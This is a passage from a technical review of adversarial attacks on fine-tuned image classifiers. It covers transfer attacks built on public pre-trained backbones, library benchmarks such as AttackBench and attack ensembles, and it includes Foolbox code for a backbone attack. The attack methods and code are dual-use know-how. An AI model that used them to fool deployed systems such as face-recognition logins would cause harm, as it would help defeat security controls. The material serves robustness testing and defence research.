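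John and Behmanush do not state the norm or the pixel scale, so other readings are possible. If ε applies to normalised colour values, the largest budget is roughly 30/255, which is too small to turn most pictures into the grey image. Undefended classifiers of photographs should still have close to zero accuracy at that budget, since Wang and colleagues measured 0.00% at 8/255. If ε is an ℓ2 length, a budget of 0.5 is small enough for some images to withstand a gradient attack, particularly if the attacker works on enlarged pictures. But random noise of that length would be practically invisible and couldn't reduce DenseNet121's accuracy to 17.24% on CIFAR-10. The same objection applies to a scale from 0 to 255, on which 0.5 is half a colour step. None of these readings makes the whole set of results plausible.

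The paper's advice on choosing a model is therefore unreliable. It recommends MobileNet for MNIST because of its high accuracy under attack, which comes from the noise and PGD results. Each model's lowest accuracy across the three attacks is 21.23% for DenseNet121, 10.22% for MobileNetV2 and 7.31% for ResNet50, so the recommended model ranks second. This ranking also means little, because all three figures come from the same doubtful set-up.

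A rerun would take little compute if the twelve fine-tuned networks still exist. Its report should give the attack library and version, the norm, the pixel scale, the number of steps, step size and restarts for PGD, and whether the attack alters the image before or after resizing and normalisation. Accuracy at each ε would be far more useful than a highest and lowest value, and the list should begin at ε = 0, where the result has to match clean accuracy. For the three photographic datasets, the most informative ℓ∞ budgets are probably 1/255 and 2/255. At 8/255, all the models are likely to score too close to zero to compare. A minimum-norm attack doesn't need a preset budget, and its results could be used to rank the models by the median change needed to cause a misclassification.

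## 2018 to 2026: attacks prepared on the public pre-trained model

Developers who fine-tune a model usually keep the new weights private, but the backbone is often public. An attacker can therefore know most of a model without seeing it. In a ten-class ResNet-50 with a frozen backbone, the private last layer holds less than 0.1% of the weights. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, but the starting values are public.

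Arakelyan and colleagues call this intermediate level of access grey-box. Their attacker always has the backbone and may also know the fine-tuning dataset, the number of new layers, and whether the developer updated all the weights or only those in the new layers.

### Early attacks on transfer learning

In 2018, Bolun Wang and colleagues attacked fine-tuned models using the public backbone and one target image from the class they wanted the model to predict. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) describes how the attacker alters a source image until its features, the numbers the backbone passes to the next layer, resemble those of the target image. The private layers then receive almost the same input for both images, so they tend to produce the same prediction.

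Rezaei and Liu removed the need for a target image. They used VGG-Face, a public face-recognition network that represents each image as 4,096 features. Their attack builds an image that makes one feature very large and the rest zero. The last layer multiplies each feature by one weight per class, so the class with the largest weight for that feature gets by far the highest score. The attacker can't choose the class, but any class is enough to get past a face-recognition login.

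Classifiers retrained to recognise five people gave an answer with over 99% confidence for 87.82% of these images, compared with 12.60% of photographs of strangers. The attack grew weaker as the developer retrained more of the backbone's layers. It sets no limit on how much an image can change, so its images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. They are also easy to detect, since the attack's target feature value is 1,000 and the highest value Rezaei and Liu saw for a real face was 47.22.

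In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on MNIST digits and used it to compute small FGSM changes to images from USPS, another set of handwritten digits, with a budget of about 16/255. They then tested the altered images on three USPS classifiers that differed in their starting weights.

| Starting weights of the USPS classifier | Accuracy on altered images |
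|---|---|
| Random | over 80% |
| From a third network, also the starting point of the MNIST classifier | 70.59% |
| From the MNIST classifier itself | 17.53% |

Zhang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning made models more robust to white-box FGSM. On one pair of digit datasets, accuracy under attack rose from 50.86% to 84.96%. This result is doubtful because FGSM takes only one step. In the USPS experiment, images prepared on the MNIST classifier lowered accuracy more than white-box FGSM, which suggests the white-box attack was failing.

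### Attacks without knowledge of the task

The 2020 attack needed a source classifier with the same classes as the target. Later attacks work on the backbone's features instead, so the attacker does not need to know the classes. In 2022, Ban and Dong introduced pre-trained adversarial perturbations (PAP), a method that computes a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image, by strengthening the backbone's responses in its early layers.

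*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdvEncoder, which trains a network to generate such a pattern. The pattern moves each image's features away from their original values and disturbs the image's fine texture. The attacker needs neither the pre-training images nor the fine-tuning images. Patterns computed on CIFAR-10 images had success rates from 30.11% to 71.88% against STL-10 classifiers across 14 pre-training methods.

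### The backbone attack

Arakelyan and colleagues alter each image separately, which usually makes an attack stronger. Their backbone attack is PGD with a new loss. If B(x) is the list of features for the original image x, and x′ is the altered image, the attack maximises

L = 1 − cos(B(x), B(x′)).

The loss is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose the original features are (3, 4). Altered features of (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96 and a loss of 0.04, while (4, −3) gives a loss of 1. Doubling the features to (6, 8) gives a loss of 0, which is reasonable because it also doubles the scores of a linear last layer without bias terms, so the predicted class stays the same.

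The formula contains no label and no final layer, so the attacker can compute its gradient from the public backbone alone. The attack takes the same steps as ordinary PGD, but it needs the random start because the loss is at its minimum when x′ equals x. The gradient there is zero, which gives the attack no direction to follow.

### Testing the attack on 352 models

Arakelyan and colleagues began with 21 backbones pre-trained on images without human labels, ranging from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to small vision transformers. They adapted each backbone to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Oxford Pets and Oxford Flowers in four ways, adding either one or three new layers and updating either only those layers or all the weights.

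This gives 16 models per backbone, or 336 in total. The other 16 probably come from a separate experiment that trained one backbone's models again with a different batch size. Each model served as a target, and the others with the same backbone served as surrogates, which makes 5,040 pairs. Running targeted and untargeted versions of FGSM and PGD on each pair would give 20,160 comparisons, which fits the reported total of about 20,000.

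The main comparison appears only in charts, so the table gives it in words.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Only new layers trained | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box PGD | the whole target model | reference | reference |
| Backbone attack | the backbone | close to white-box | close to white-box |
| Surrogate attack | another model with the same backbone | close to white-box | much weaker |
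| Square Attack | the target's scores, 10 queries | weaker than the backbone attack | weaker than the backbone attack |

The last row is a poor test of query-based attacks because Square Attack had only ten queries, compared with 5,000 in AutoAttack. Arakelyan and colleagues nevertheless call this baseline strong. They did not test a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump, which could do almost nothing with ten queries. The backbone attack's real advantage is that it needs no queries.

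For surrogate attacks, the most useful extra information was whether the developer had updated all the weights. The dataset came second, and the number of new layers mattered least.

Another experiment compared the backbone attack with attacks that used surrogates trained by the target's recipe, apart from the batch size. The backbone attack did at least as well on average. Since the surrogates started from the same backbone, the result shows that an attacker who already has the backbone gains little from the recipe. Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that knowing the backbone's weights is worth as much as knowing everything else about the training, but this experiment did not test an attacker who knew the recipe without the weights.

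The paper also lists average transfer success for each backbone and dataset. These are five of the 21 rows, in percentages:

| Backbone and pre-training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, colorization | 89.86 | 98.07 | 24.91 | 50.12 |
| ResNet-50, RotNet | 47.71 | 72.61 | 37.86 | 45.69 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 51.57 | 65.91 | 30.26 | 44.12 |
| ResNet-50, NPID | 58.37 | 80.39 | 49.77 | 48.42 |
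| DeiT-Small, DINO | 63.37 | 85.08 | 26.56 | 47.26 |

The high success rates in the first row may partly reflect poor classifiers, because they include images that the model misclassified before the attack. A model that gives every image the same answer is wrong on 90% of CIFAR-10 and 99% of CIFAR-100, and the rates for all five colorization backbones, which learned by adding colour to grey pictures, are close to those figures. Most of the other averages are far below 100%.

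### Choosing which layer to attack

*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) had already reported higher success rates with a similar attack, DTA, on vision transformers. A transformer represents an image as a series of tokens, most of which describe one patch each. DTA lowers the average cosine similarity between each token's original and altered features.

The best layer to attack depends on how the backbone was pre-trained. In their tests it was an early layer for MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images, a middle layer for DINO, and a late one for AugReg, which learns from labels. DTA therefore searches for it:

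1. Attack the first layer for three steps. If the average cosine falls below 0.25, keep the result.
2. Otherwise, attack all the layers from a third of the way up to the last one together.
3. Pick the four layers whose average cosine fell lowest, and attack those four from a new random start.

The published update formula for DTA adds the gradient of the cosine, but an implementation has to subtract it to make the features less similar.

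The table shows average success rates at 10/255 across three backbones and ten datasets. NRDM is an older attack that also alters features image by image, and AdaptFormer is a type of adapter. The rates include images the model misclassified before the attack.

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | 93.11% | 95.22% | 95.32% |
| NRDM | 82.49% | 85.81% | 92.53% |
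| PAP | 50.72% | 63.22% | 66.50% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that parameter-efficient methods leave a model more exposed than full fine-tuning because they keep the public weights fixed. For DTA, almost all of the difference comes from the DINO backbone, where the success rate rises from 88.13% under full fine-tuning to 94.32% under LoRA. With AugReg it falls slightly, from 96.44% to 95.78%, and with MAE it rises by less than a percentage point. The difference can be larger on a particular task. On SVHN's house numbers, which look little like ImageNet photographs, DTA's success rate with DINO rises from 37.09% under full fine-tuning to 78.00% under LoRA.

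A robust backbone helps much more than the choice of tuning method. Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned a transformer that had been trained on adversarial examples at 8/255. Success rates for all three attacks dropped below 30% with full fine-tuning and below 45% with LoRA.

The approach also works on tasks other than classification. DTA reduced an object detector's average precision from 51.5 to 35.6. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, report successful attacks on captioning, image retrieval and depth estimation. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) applies the same threat model to public video networks.

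### Forcing a particular answer

The attacks above only make the model wrong. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, return to the 2018 idea of imitating a target image, but without knowing the downstream task. The attacker picks a "threat image" xₜ and trains a network to generate a separate change δ for each input. With E as the public encoder (the backbone), training minimises

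2 · ‖E(x + δ) − E(xₜ)‖₂ + ‖δ‖₂.

The first term moves the altered image's features towards those of the threat image, and the second keeps the change small. If the features match closely enough, the private classifier gives both images the same label, although the attacker may not know that label.

Lei and colleagues fine-tuned six encoders together with new STL-10 classifiers, then used the original encoders to attack the fine-tuned models. Average success rates ranged from 84.26% to 100%, counting an attack as successful only if the model gave the image the threat image's label. Lei and colleagues attribute these rates to the encoders' weights changing very little during fine-tuning.

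Cosine distance proved unreliable for targeted attacks. In a CIFAR-10 test with six frozen encoders, it gave 0% success on two of them, where Euclidean distance gave 100%. A targeted attack has to bring the features close to a particular point, so their length matters as well as their direction, and cosine distance ignores length. This matters less for an untargeted attack, which can move the features in any harmful direction.

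The percentages rest on narrow evidence. Most of the encoders were small ResNet-18 networks pre-trained on CIFAR-10, and every task had ten classes. Lei and colleagues also do not state the perturbation budget ε, and with a large enough budget an attacker could replace each picture with the threat image.

### Can the attacker predict success?

In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) object that average success rates exaggerate the danger of transfer attacks. An attacker trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system has one attempt, so an 80% chance of success may not be enough. They argue that the attacker cannot tell in advance whether a particular image will work.

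Researchers trained 101 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same design and data but different random starting weights. They used HopSkipJump to make 10,000 adversarial examples on one network, the surrogate, and tried them on the other 100, the targets. On average, an example fooled 36% of the targets. They then compared two surrogates that differed only in their starting weights, using matching attack settings. After they excluded the examples that fooled no target, the two surrogates' results agreed only 27% of the time.

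The experiment does not cover fine-tuned models, because none of its targets shared starting weights with a surrogate. Katzir and Elovici themselves name random starting weights as one cause of the unpredictability, and a public backbone removes much of that randomness. In the USPS experiment, which varied this factor, sharing the source model's weights cut accuracy from over 80% to 17.53%. HopSkipJump also stops very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where a small difference between two models can undo the attack. The backbone attack instead moves the features as far as the budget allows.

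Zheng and colleagues found that the lower the cosine similarity DTA reached on the public backbone, the more often it succeeded on the fine-tuned model. This is a useful predictor, but they compared averages for whole layers, and an attacker with one attempt needs a prediction for one image.

The objection therefore holds for single attempts unless success is nearly certain. DTA comes close to that on some tasks, but the averages that Arakelyan and colleagues report do not. An attacker also has to identify the right backbone. Lei and colleagues' generator, trained on an encoder pre-trained with the SwAV method, achieved 93.30% targeted success on one unrelated encoder and 3.61% on another. These problems matter much less to an attacker who can tolerate many failures.

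### Moving the model away from its public backbone

If these attacks work because the fine-tuned model resembles its backbone, a developer might defend against them by changing the backbone during fine-tuning. In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) first tried simpler defences against AdvEncoder and PAP. When they used adversarial training on the last layer alone, the attacks' average success rate stayed above 50%, because the attacker still knew almost the whole network. Pruning (deleting less important weights) helped only slightly, even when it lowered accuracy by nearly 30%.

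The paper's method, Gen-AF, trains the whole model on adversarial examples but gives the encoder a learning rate 50 times lower than the classifier's. An extra loss term preserves the relative positions of clean images in feature space. A second stage then uses ordinary images to retrain the layers that matter least for robustness. The table shows results for a SimCLR encoder adapted to STL-10, with attacks limited to 10/255.

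| Fine-tuning method | Clean accuracy | Under PAP | Under AdvEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 22.19% | 20.97% | 19.04% |
| TRADES | 50.79% | 50.59% | 50.66% |
| Gen-AF | 68.69% | 65.48% | 62.28% |

Gen-AF clearly preserves more clean accuracy, but the table provides little evidence about robustness because the attacks barely affect any of the models. Under another universal attack, the TRADES model scored 50.95%, slightly above its clean accuracy. Each attack uses the same pattern for every image, and that pattern comes from the original encoder. A white-box attack on the final weights would be a much harder test.

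The same problem affects a defence that Zheng and colleagues tried, which was to fine-tune an AugReg transformer on DTA examples. The model kept 87.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under DTA at 10/255. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an adversarially fine-tuned transformer kept only about 41% under AutoAttack at the smaller budget of 8/255. The higher figure probably means that attacks prepared on the public backbone no longer transferred well to the fine-tuned model, which is useful if the weights stay private but isn't general robustness.

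### Adding the backbone attack to a Foolbox test

Foolbox's PGD needs a model that outputs class scores, but a backbone outputs only features. A small wrapper can turn the feature distance into two scores. The code below reuses `fmodel`, `images`, `labels` and `budgets` from the earlier test. `backbone` is the original public network without its last layer. It is on the same device as the images and includes the enlargement and normalisation steps.

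```python
class FeatureDistance(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, backbone, clean):
        super().__init__()
        self.backbone = backbone
        with torch.no_grad():
            z0 = backbone(clean).flatten(1)
        self.register_buffer("z0", z0)

    def forward(self, x):
        z = self.backbone(x).flatten(1)
        cos = torch.nn.functional.cosine_similarity(z, self.z0)
        return torch.stack([cos, torch.zeros_like(cos)], dim=1)

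public = FeatureDistance(backbone.eval(), images).eval()
surrogate = fb.PyTorchModel(public, bounds=(0, 1))
dummy = torch.zeros_like(labels)
attack = fb.attacks.LinfPGD(steps=100)
_, altered, _ = attack(surrogate, images, dummy, epsilons=budgets[1:])

for eps, x in zip(budgets[1:], altered):
    print(eps, fb.accuracy(fmodel, x, labels))
```

The first score is the cosine and the second is always zero. Every image has the dummy label 0, so PGD tries to lower the first score. The cross-entropy loss rises whenever the cosine falls, and ℓ∞ PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so its steps are the same as those of the backbone attack. This loss needs a random start, which LinfPGD uses by default. The code ignores the success array because that array refers to the two artificial scores. The last two lines measure the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the altered images. The wrapper stores the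 clean features of one batch, so each new batch needs its own wrapper.

The tester should compare the result with white-box PGD on the same images and at the same budget. These accuracies are invented:

| White-box PGD | Backbone attack | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | an attacker hardly needs the private weights |
| 0% | 70% | keeping the weights private hinders this attack |
| 60% | 20% | the white-box test is failing |

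Testing only the final model can't distinguish the first two cases, because both give 0%. In the third case, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples. The tester should look for masked gradients or a set-up error, and combine the two results image by image.

A 70% result may only mean that the cosine loss works poorly on that backbone, so it is worth running the attack again with DTA's layer search or Euclidean distance before concluding that private weights give any protection. A company with ten classifiers built on one backbone can prepare the altered images once, from a shared set of test pictures, and reuse them on every model whose task those pictures fit.

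## 2024 to 2026: comparing the toolkits and replacing the single score

A results table that lists "PGD" or "DeepFool" should also name the library, because an attack's strength can depend on its implementation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. The code came from Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, Torchattacks and two other libraries that work with PyTorch, AdvLib and DeepRobust, as well as from the attacks' inventors where possible. Some attacks performed almost identically in every library, while others lost most of their strength in one of them.

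### One limit for every attack

The five CIFAR-10 models were an undefended network and four defended ones, including Xiao and colleagues' gradient-masking network. The four ImageNet models were an ordinary ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks. Cinà and colleagues attacked the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet images. They left some of the weaker implementations out of the ImageNet tests to save computation.

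AttackBench stops each attack after 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward and backward passes. This is fairer than counting steps, because a step takes one backward pass in some attacks and several in others. The limit allows about 1,000 steps of an attack such as PGD. AttackBench kept the default settings of all implementations except those of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which usually run for far longer and had to be shortened. It also keeps the smallest successful change from the whole run, whereas many libraries return only the last one.

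AttackBench estimates the smallest change a fixed-budget attack needs by running the attack up to ten times with different budgets. In ℓ∞, the first budget is 1/255. AttackBench doubles the budget after each failure and halves it after each success until one budget has failed and another has succeeded, then narrows the gap with a binary search. For example, if an attack can fool the model on an image only at 2.6/255 or above, it fails at 1/255 and 2/255 and succeeds at 4/255. The seven remaining runs then locate the threshold to within about 0.016/255.

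### From a curve to a score

Once every image has a distance, counting the distances that exceed each ε gives the robustness curve. The median perturbation is the budget at which the attack has fooled the model on half the images. The area under the curve combines all budgets into one number, and a stronger attack gives a smaller area.

Areas for different models aren't comparable, because they depend on each model's clean accuracy and robustness. Cinà and colleagues therefore compare each attack with the best result that all the tested attacks achieve together. For each image, they take the smallest distance that any attack found. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this combined curve reaches zero, A the area under one attack's curve up to ε₀, A* the area under the combined curve, and ρ the clean accuracy. Then

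optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*).

An attack that finds the smallest known change for every image scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0.

The example below has two attacks and five images, all of which the model classifies correctly before the attack. Distances are in units of 1/255. The area is the average distance, with any distance above ε₀ = 7 counted as 7.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Median | Area | Optimality |
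|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 4.2 | 0.875 |
| Attack B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4.2 | 0.875 |
| Smaller distance | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 3.8 | 1 |

Attack A looks stronger at a budget of 4, where robust accuracy is 40% under A and 60% under B, but attack B looks stronger at a budget of 5, where it is 40% under A and 20% under B. Over the whole curve they are equally good, each with an optimality of (7 − 4.2) / (7 − 3.8) = 0.875. Taking the smaller of the two distances for each image gives a stronger attack than either one alone.

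The score has two weaknesses. It would not change if attack A failed on image 5, because every distance above 7 counts the same. It also depends on which other attacks are in the pool. If someone adds an attack that needs distances of only 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the optimality of A and B falls from 0.875 to 0.44, although neither attack has changed. A high optimality therefore means only that an attack is close to the best one tested.

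### The same attack in different libraries

The table gives average optimality over the five CIFAR-10 or four ImageNet models. The fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack reduces its budget after each success and increases it after each failure.

| Attack | Norm and dataset | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | five libraries, 62.9% | the same |
| PGD | ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | AdvLib, 93.2% | ART, 88.2% |
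| Iterative FGSM | ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | Foolbox, 88.3% | ART, 22.6% |
| FMN | ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | AdvLib, 90.8% | Foolbox, 53.9% |
| APGD | ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | original code, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% |
| APGD | ℓ∞, ImageNet | AdvLib, 97.0% | original code, 39.1% |

FGSM takes a single step, so the toolkits' versions of it can differ little. The averages for PGD are close too, but the gaps on individual models are larger. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, PGD's optimality ranges from 96.9% with AdvLib to 77.4% with ART. Torchattacks scores 88.6% on that network and 97.8% on a strongly defended one. Torchattacks' default step of 2/255 would explain the difference. When the search tries a budget of 1/255 or less, one such step can move a colour value across its entire permitted range.

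ART's low score for APGD in ℓ1 comes mainly from a default setting. ART starts the attack from five random points, and the original code from one. Extra starts normally make an attack stronger, but here they use up the 2,000 passes before the search reaches small perturbation budgets. Ten runs of 100 steps fit the limit exactly with one start each, but with five starts each, two runs could exhaust it. The 25.6% is therefore weak evidence of how ART's APGD would perform at one fixed ε with no limit on passes.

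On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored far below AdvLib's version. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original uses cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib uses the DLR loss, which ignores the scale of the logits. The loss is probably not the whole explanation, because Foolbox's iterative FGSM also uses cross-entropy and scored 98.0% on the same models in the same norm.

Some implementations use more backward passes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner's attack needs the gradient of the difference between two logits, which can be computed in one backward pass. ART uses two, computing a gradient for each logit and then subtracting them. The original code for FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, does the same.

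Other faults stop an attack from running. Foolbox's FMN crashes in ℓ0, and Torchattacks' version of FAB crashes in ℓ1 because the code for that norm is missing. Torchattacks' DeepFool can fail on a whole batch because of one label. These errors delay testing, but the tester at least notices them.

Slow code can also lead testers to use weaker tests. AdvLib was the only library whose fixed-budget attacks accept a different ε for each image in a batch, which makes the search for the smallest budget much faster. On ImageNet, with the same number of passes, AdvLib's APGD took 334 seconds and Foolbox's iterative FGSM took 1,294.

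Some of AttackBench's developers had a stake in the ranking because they had also developed AdvLib, FMN and other attacks that scored well. The benchmark's code is public, so outsiders can check the results. Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues have also released it as a Python package, *AttackBenchLib*.

### Which Foolbox attacks to use

Foolbox's implementations include some of the best and worst in the study. Its iterative FGSM (BIM) scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞ and beat its PGD on all five CIFAR-10 models, perhaps because BIM's default step size is ε/5 instead of ε/30. In ℓ2, Foolbox's decoupled direction and norm (DDN) attack tied with AdvLib's version for the highest score on both datasets. DDN takes the direction of each step from the gradient and adjusts the length of the total change separately.

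Foolbox's DeepFool scored only 40.6% on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2. The original code scored 40.7%, so the weakness lies in the attack itself. DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, so it used only a small part of its allowance on most models.

The Brendel–Bethge attack, which uses gradients to follow the decision boundary and is distinct from the Boundary Attack, had the lowest Foolbox scores, at 30.9% in ℓ2 and 32.0% in ℓ∞. It needs a misclassified image to start from and apparently often failed to get one, so its low averages reflect the starting procedure more than the method. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network in ℓ2, it made no backward passes and recorded success on 5.4% of images, when the network already misclassified about 5.2% without any attack. On one defended network, it ran properly in ℓ∞ and scored 90.7%.

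The appendix of *AttackBench* gives the attack an optimality of 26.5% for the run in which it fooled almost no new images. By the definition above, the score should have been close to zero. Scores for attacks that rarely succeed are therefore unreliable, but this doesn't affect the comparisons in the table, where the attacks nearly always succeed.

Foolbox's FMN shows why a high success rate is not enough to judge an attack's implementation. In ℓ∞, its scores matched those of the original code on every CIFAR-10 model. In ℓ2, it fooled four of the five models on every image, but it needed much larger changes than the original. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to check an implementation before relying on it. For a minimum-norm attack, that means comparing its distances with those of another attack on the same images.

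The code below does this in ℓ∞ for the fine-tuned network from the earlier Foolbox test. It runs FMN and iterative FGSM, keeps the smaller distance for each image, and prints the median and several points on the curve.

```python
def size(x):
    return (x - images).flatten(1).abs().amax(dim=1)

fmn = fb.attacks.LInfFMNAttack(steps=1000)
_, x, found = fmn(fmodel, images, labels, epsilons=None)
dist = torch.where(found, size(x), torch.inf)

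bim = fb.attacks.LinfBasicIterativeAttack(steps=100)
_, altered, found = bim(fmodel, images, labels, epsilons=budgets)
for x, ok in zip(altered, found):
    dist = torch.minimum(dist, torch.where(ok, size(x), torch.inf))

print("median:", dist.median())
for eps in budgets:
    print(eps, (dist > eps + 1e-6).float().mean())
```

With `epsilons=None`, Foolbox looks for the smallest change, with no limit on its size. A failed attack gets an infinite distance, and the budget of zero gives a distance of zero to images the model already misclassifies. The small tolerance in the last line prevents rounding errors from turning a success at exactly ε into a failure. The curve is most accurate at the listed budgets because iterative FGSM runs only at those values.

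### Building an ensemble for a given cost

No attack in AttackBench reached 100% optimality, so combining attacks should give a better estimate. But it is hard to decide how much computation to give each one. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed a way to decide this, using seven minimum-norm attacks. One of the seven is their own version of APGD, which adjusts its budget during a single run. They also included repeat runs from random starting points and runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

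They had 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, and used 17 of them to build an ensemble for each norm:

1. Start with no attacks.
2. For each possible run, calculate how much average optimality would rise if the run received a larger allowance, in multiples of 100 passes up to 1,000.
3. Divide each gain by the number of extra passes, and choose the increase with the highest ratio.
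4. Repeat until the total reaches the limit.

The ensembles stop at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. The smallest ℓ∞ ensemble uses 800 passes on FMN, 800 on APGD with cross-entropy and 2,400 on APGD with the DLR loss, mostly on random restarts. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a tester can start with 4,000 passes and continue the same run later.

Scionis and colleagues then compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. The table shows the results for 12,000 passes. The last two columns use the standard budget for each norm, which for ℓ∞ is the one RobustBench uses.

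| Norm | Average optimality, AutoAttack | Average optimality, ensemble | Ensemble at least as good over the curve | Ensemble at least as good at the standard ε | Average robust accuracy under the ensemble, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

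The ℓ2 result is the most convincing. On one ImageNet model, the ensemble reduced robust accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. In ℓ∞, the norm that most studies of fine-tuned models use, AutoAttack remains slightly better at the standard budgets. Four of the ensemble's five successes there are ties.

The comparison over the whole curve favours the ensemble because optimality measures closeness to the best result from the pool, and the ensemble is built from that pool while AutoAttack is not. Scionis and colleagues also had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by running it at ten budgets and interpolating linearly between the results. This approximation could matter in ℓ∞, where the two averages differ by less than half a point. Robust accuracy at a fixed ε is the fairer comparison because it depends on neither the pool nor the interpolation.

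The compute required depends on what the tester wants to know. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack used an average of between 192 and 6,691 passes per image on the held-out models, because it stops on an image once it has fooled the model. An ensemble uses more passes, 12,000, but produces the whole curve, whereas AutoAttack needs another run for each budget.

### Ranking models without choosing a budget

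Two models' robustness curves can cross, so the choice of ε can decide which model looks better. Scionis and colleagues reran AutoAttack at ten values of ε and ranked the models at each. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two.

These figures overstate the problem for anyone interested in larger ℓ∞ perturbations. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose order reversed above the standard ℓ∞ budget. Reversals below that budget matter more for ordinary fine-tuned models, which have almost no robust accuracy left at the standard budget.

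Their Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is an alternative to a single ε. For each image, they find the model that needs the largest change before it makes a mistake, and build an ideal curve from those distances. A model's DOI is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the ideal curve, both measured up to the budget at which the ideal curve reaches zero.

Suppose model X has distances of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 for five images, and model Y has a distance of 3 for all of them. The ideal distances are 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7, with an average of 4.4. Model X averages 3.8 and has a DOI of 0.86, and model Y averages 3 and has a DOI of 0.68. But at a budget of 2, robust accuracy is 60% for X and 100% for Y. Y is the better choice for a developer who expects only changes up to that size, despite its lower score. The DOI gives every budget equal weight, including large ones that an attacker may never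 use.

The index is more useful for comparing robustness across norms. Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, ranks first of 20 in that norm but 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. A developer who needs protection against changes to a few pixels could easily choose the wrong backbone from an ℓ∞ leaderboard.

The ensembles can also save time when a developer compares several fine-tuned versions of a model. Suppose one version's curve after 4,000 passes lies entirely below another's after 12,000. More passes can only lower the first curve, so Scionis and colleagues would reject the first version at once. In their ℓ∞ tests, this rule would have eliminated one CIFAR-10 model after a third of the passes. The decision is safe only if the better model's curve is accurate, because a stronger attack might lower that curve too.

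### The case for a fixed standard

AutoAttack at 8/255 has advantages that a more accurate estimate of robustness wouldn't provide. Its attacks and the usual budget have stayed the same since 2020, so a tester can compare a new CIFAR-10 model with the many published on RobustBench. A developer also can't pick the budget that makes a model look best. Optimality and the DOI can change whenever someone adds an attack or a model to the pool. Scionis and colleagues have released a fixed reference pool to limit this problem, but scores based on different pools still can't be compared.

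The ensembles also have no gradient-free attacks, so a model with masked gradients could make every attack in them fail at once. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack for such models, Xiao and colleagues' network among them. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest adding gradient-free attacks to the pool.

A developer who fine-tunes a robust backbone can report AutoAttack's result at the standard budget and use minimum-norm attacks to plot accuracy at smaller and larger budgets. For an ordinary fine-tuned model, the median perturbation size is more informative than a standard score near 0%. Publishing the perturbation size for every image would let other researchers calculate robust accuracy at any budget and add results from a new attack without rerunning the old ones.

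## What the tests leave out in real deployments

All the tests so far start from an ordinary image and allow a small change to its pixels. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a product or service whose attackers need a change that nobody could notice, and found no convincing case.

### Which attackers need small changes?

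Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they can submit:

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with a change no person could detect | none found |
| A given image or video with any change that keeps its content | an illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Anything that looks ordinary | a disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Anything that carries a certain content | image spam, malware |
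| Anything at all | a face shown to a stolen phone |

Illegal streams and image spam are documented cases of evasion, and neither resembles a pixel change of 8/255. People who stream pirated matches crop the picture, enlarge the background or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the changes. Spammers often draw an image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

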